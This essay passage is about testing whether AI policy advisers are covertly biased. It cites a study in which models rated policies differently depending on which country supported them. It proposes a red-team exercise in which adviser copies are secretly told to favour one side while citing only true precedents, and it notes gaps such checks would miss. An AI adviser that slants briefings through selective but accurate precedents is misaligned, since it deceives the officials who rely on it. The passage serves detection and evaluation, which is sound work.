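It is harder to know which precedents an even-handed adviser would cite. If most interventions of a certain kind fail, a fair adviser should usually cite failures. *Geopolitical alignment* (2026) avoids this problem by having a model rate the same policy text from 0 to 100 while randomly changing which foreign country supports it. Any consistent difference between the ratings must come from the country's name. The effect varied between models, and Gemini applied large penalties even to economic policies.

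A government could test an adviser for slanted use of precedent by describing the same border dispute many times and changing only which side is an ally. If the adviser cited Munich when the ally was losing territory and Versailles when the ally was demanding it, that would be good evidence that it favoured allies. Some differences might be justified, since the model may draw on what it knows about a named country's past behaviour. Using invented countries would rule out that justification, but it might also remove the bias the test is meant to detect.

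Researchers have tested the method on policy ratings, but apparently not on the choice of precedents or on the briefings that real officials receive. The method would miss an adviser that was slanted only on one issue, or only when a particular minister was asking. Pooling officials' questions would also create a record of the government's worries, which its rivals would want to obtain.

A ministry could test all four checks together at fairly low cost. It could set up several copies of an AI adviser, secretly instruct half of them to favour one side using only true precedents, and have staff use the checks to identify the slanted copies. The honest copies matter as much as the slanted ones, because a check that made officials suspect every briefing would not help them tell the two apart.
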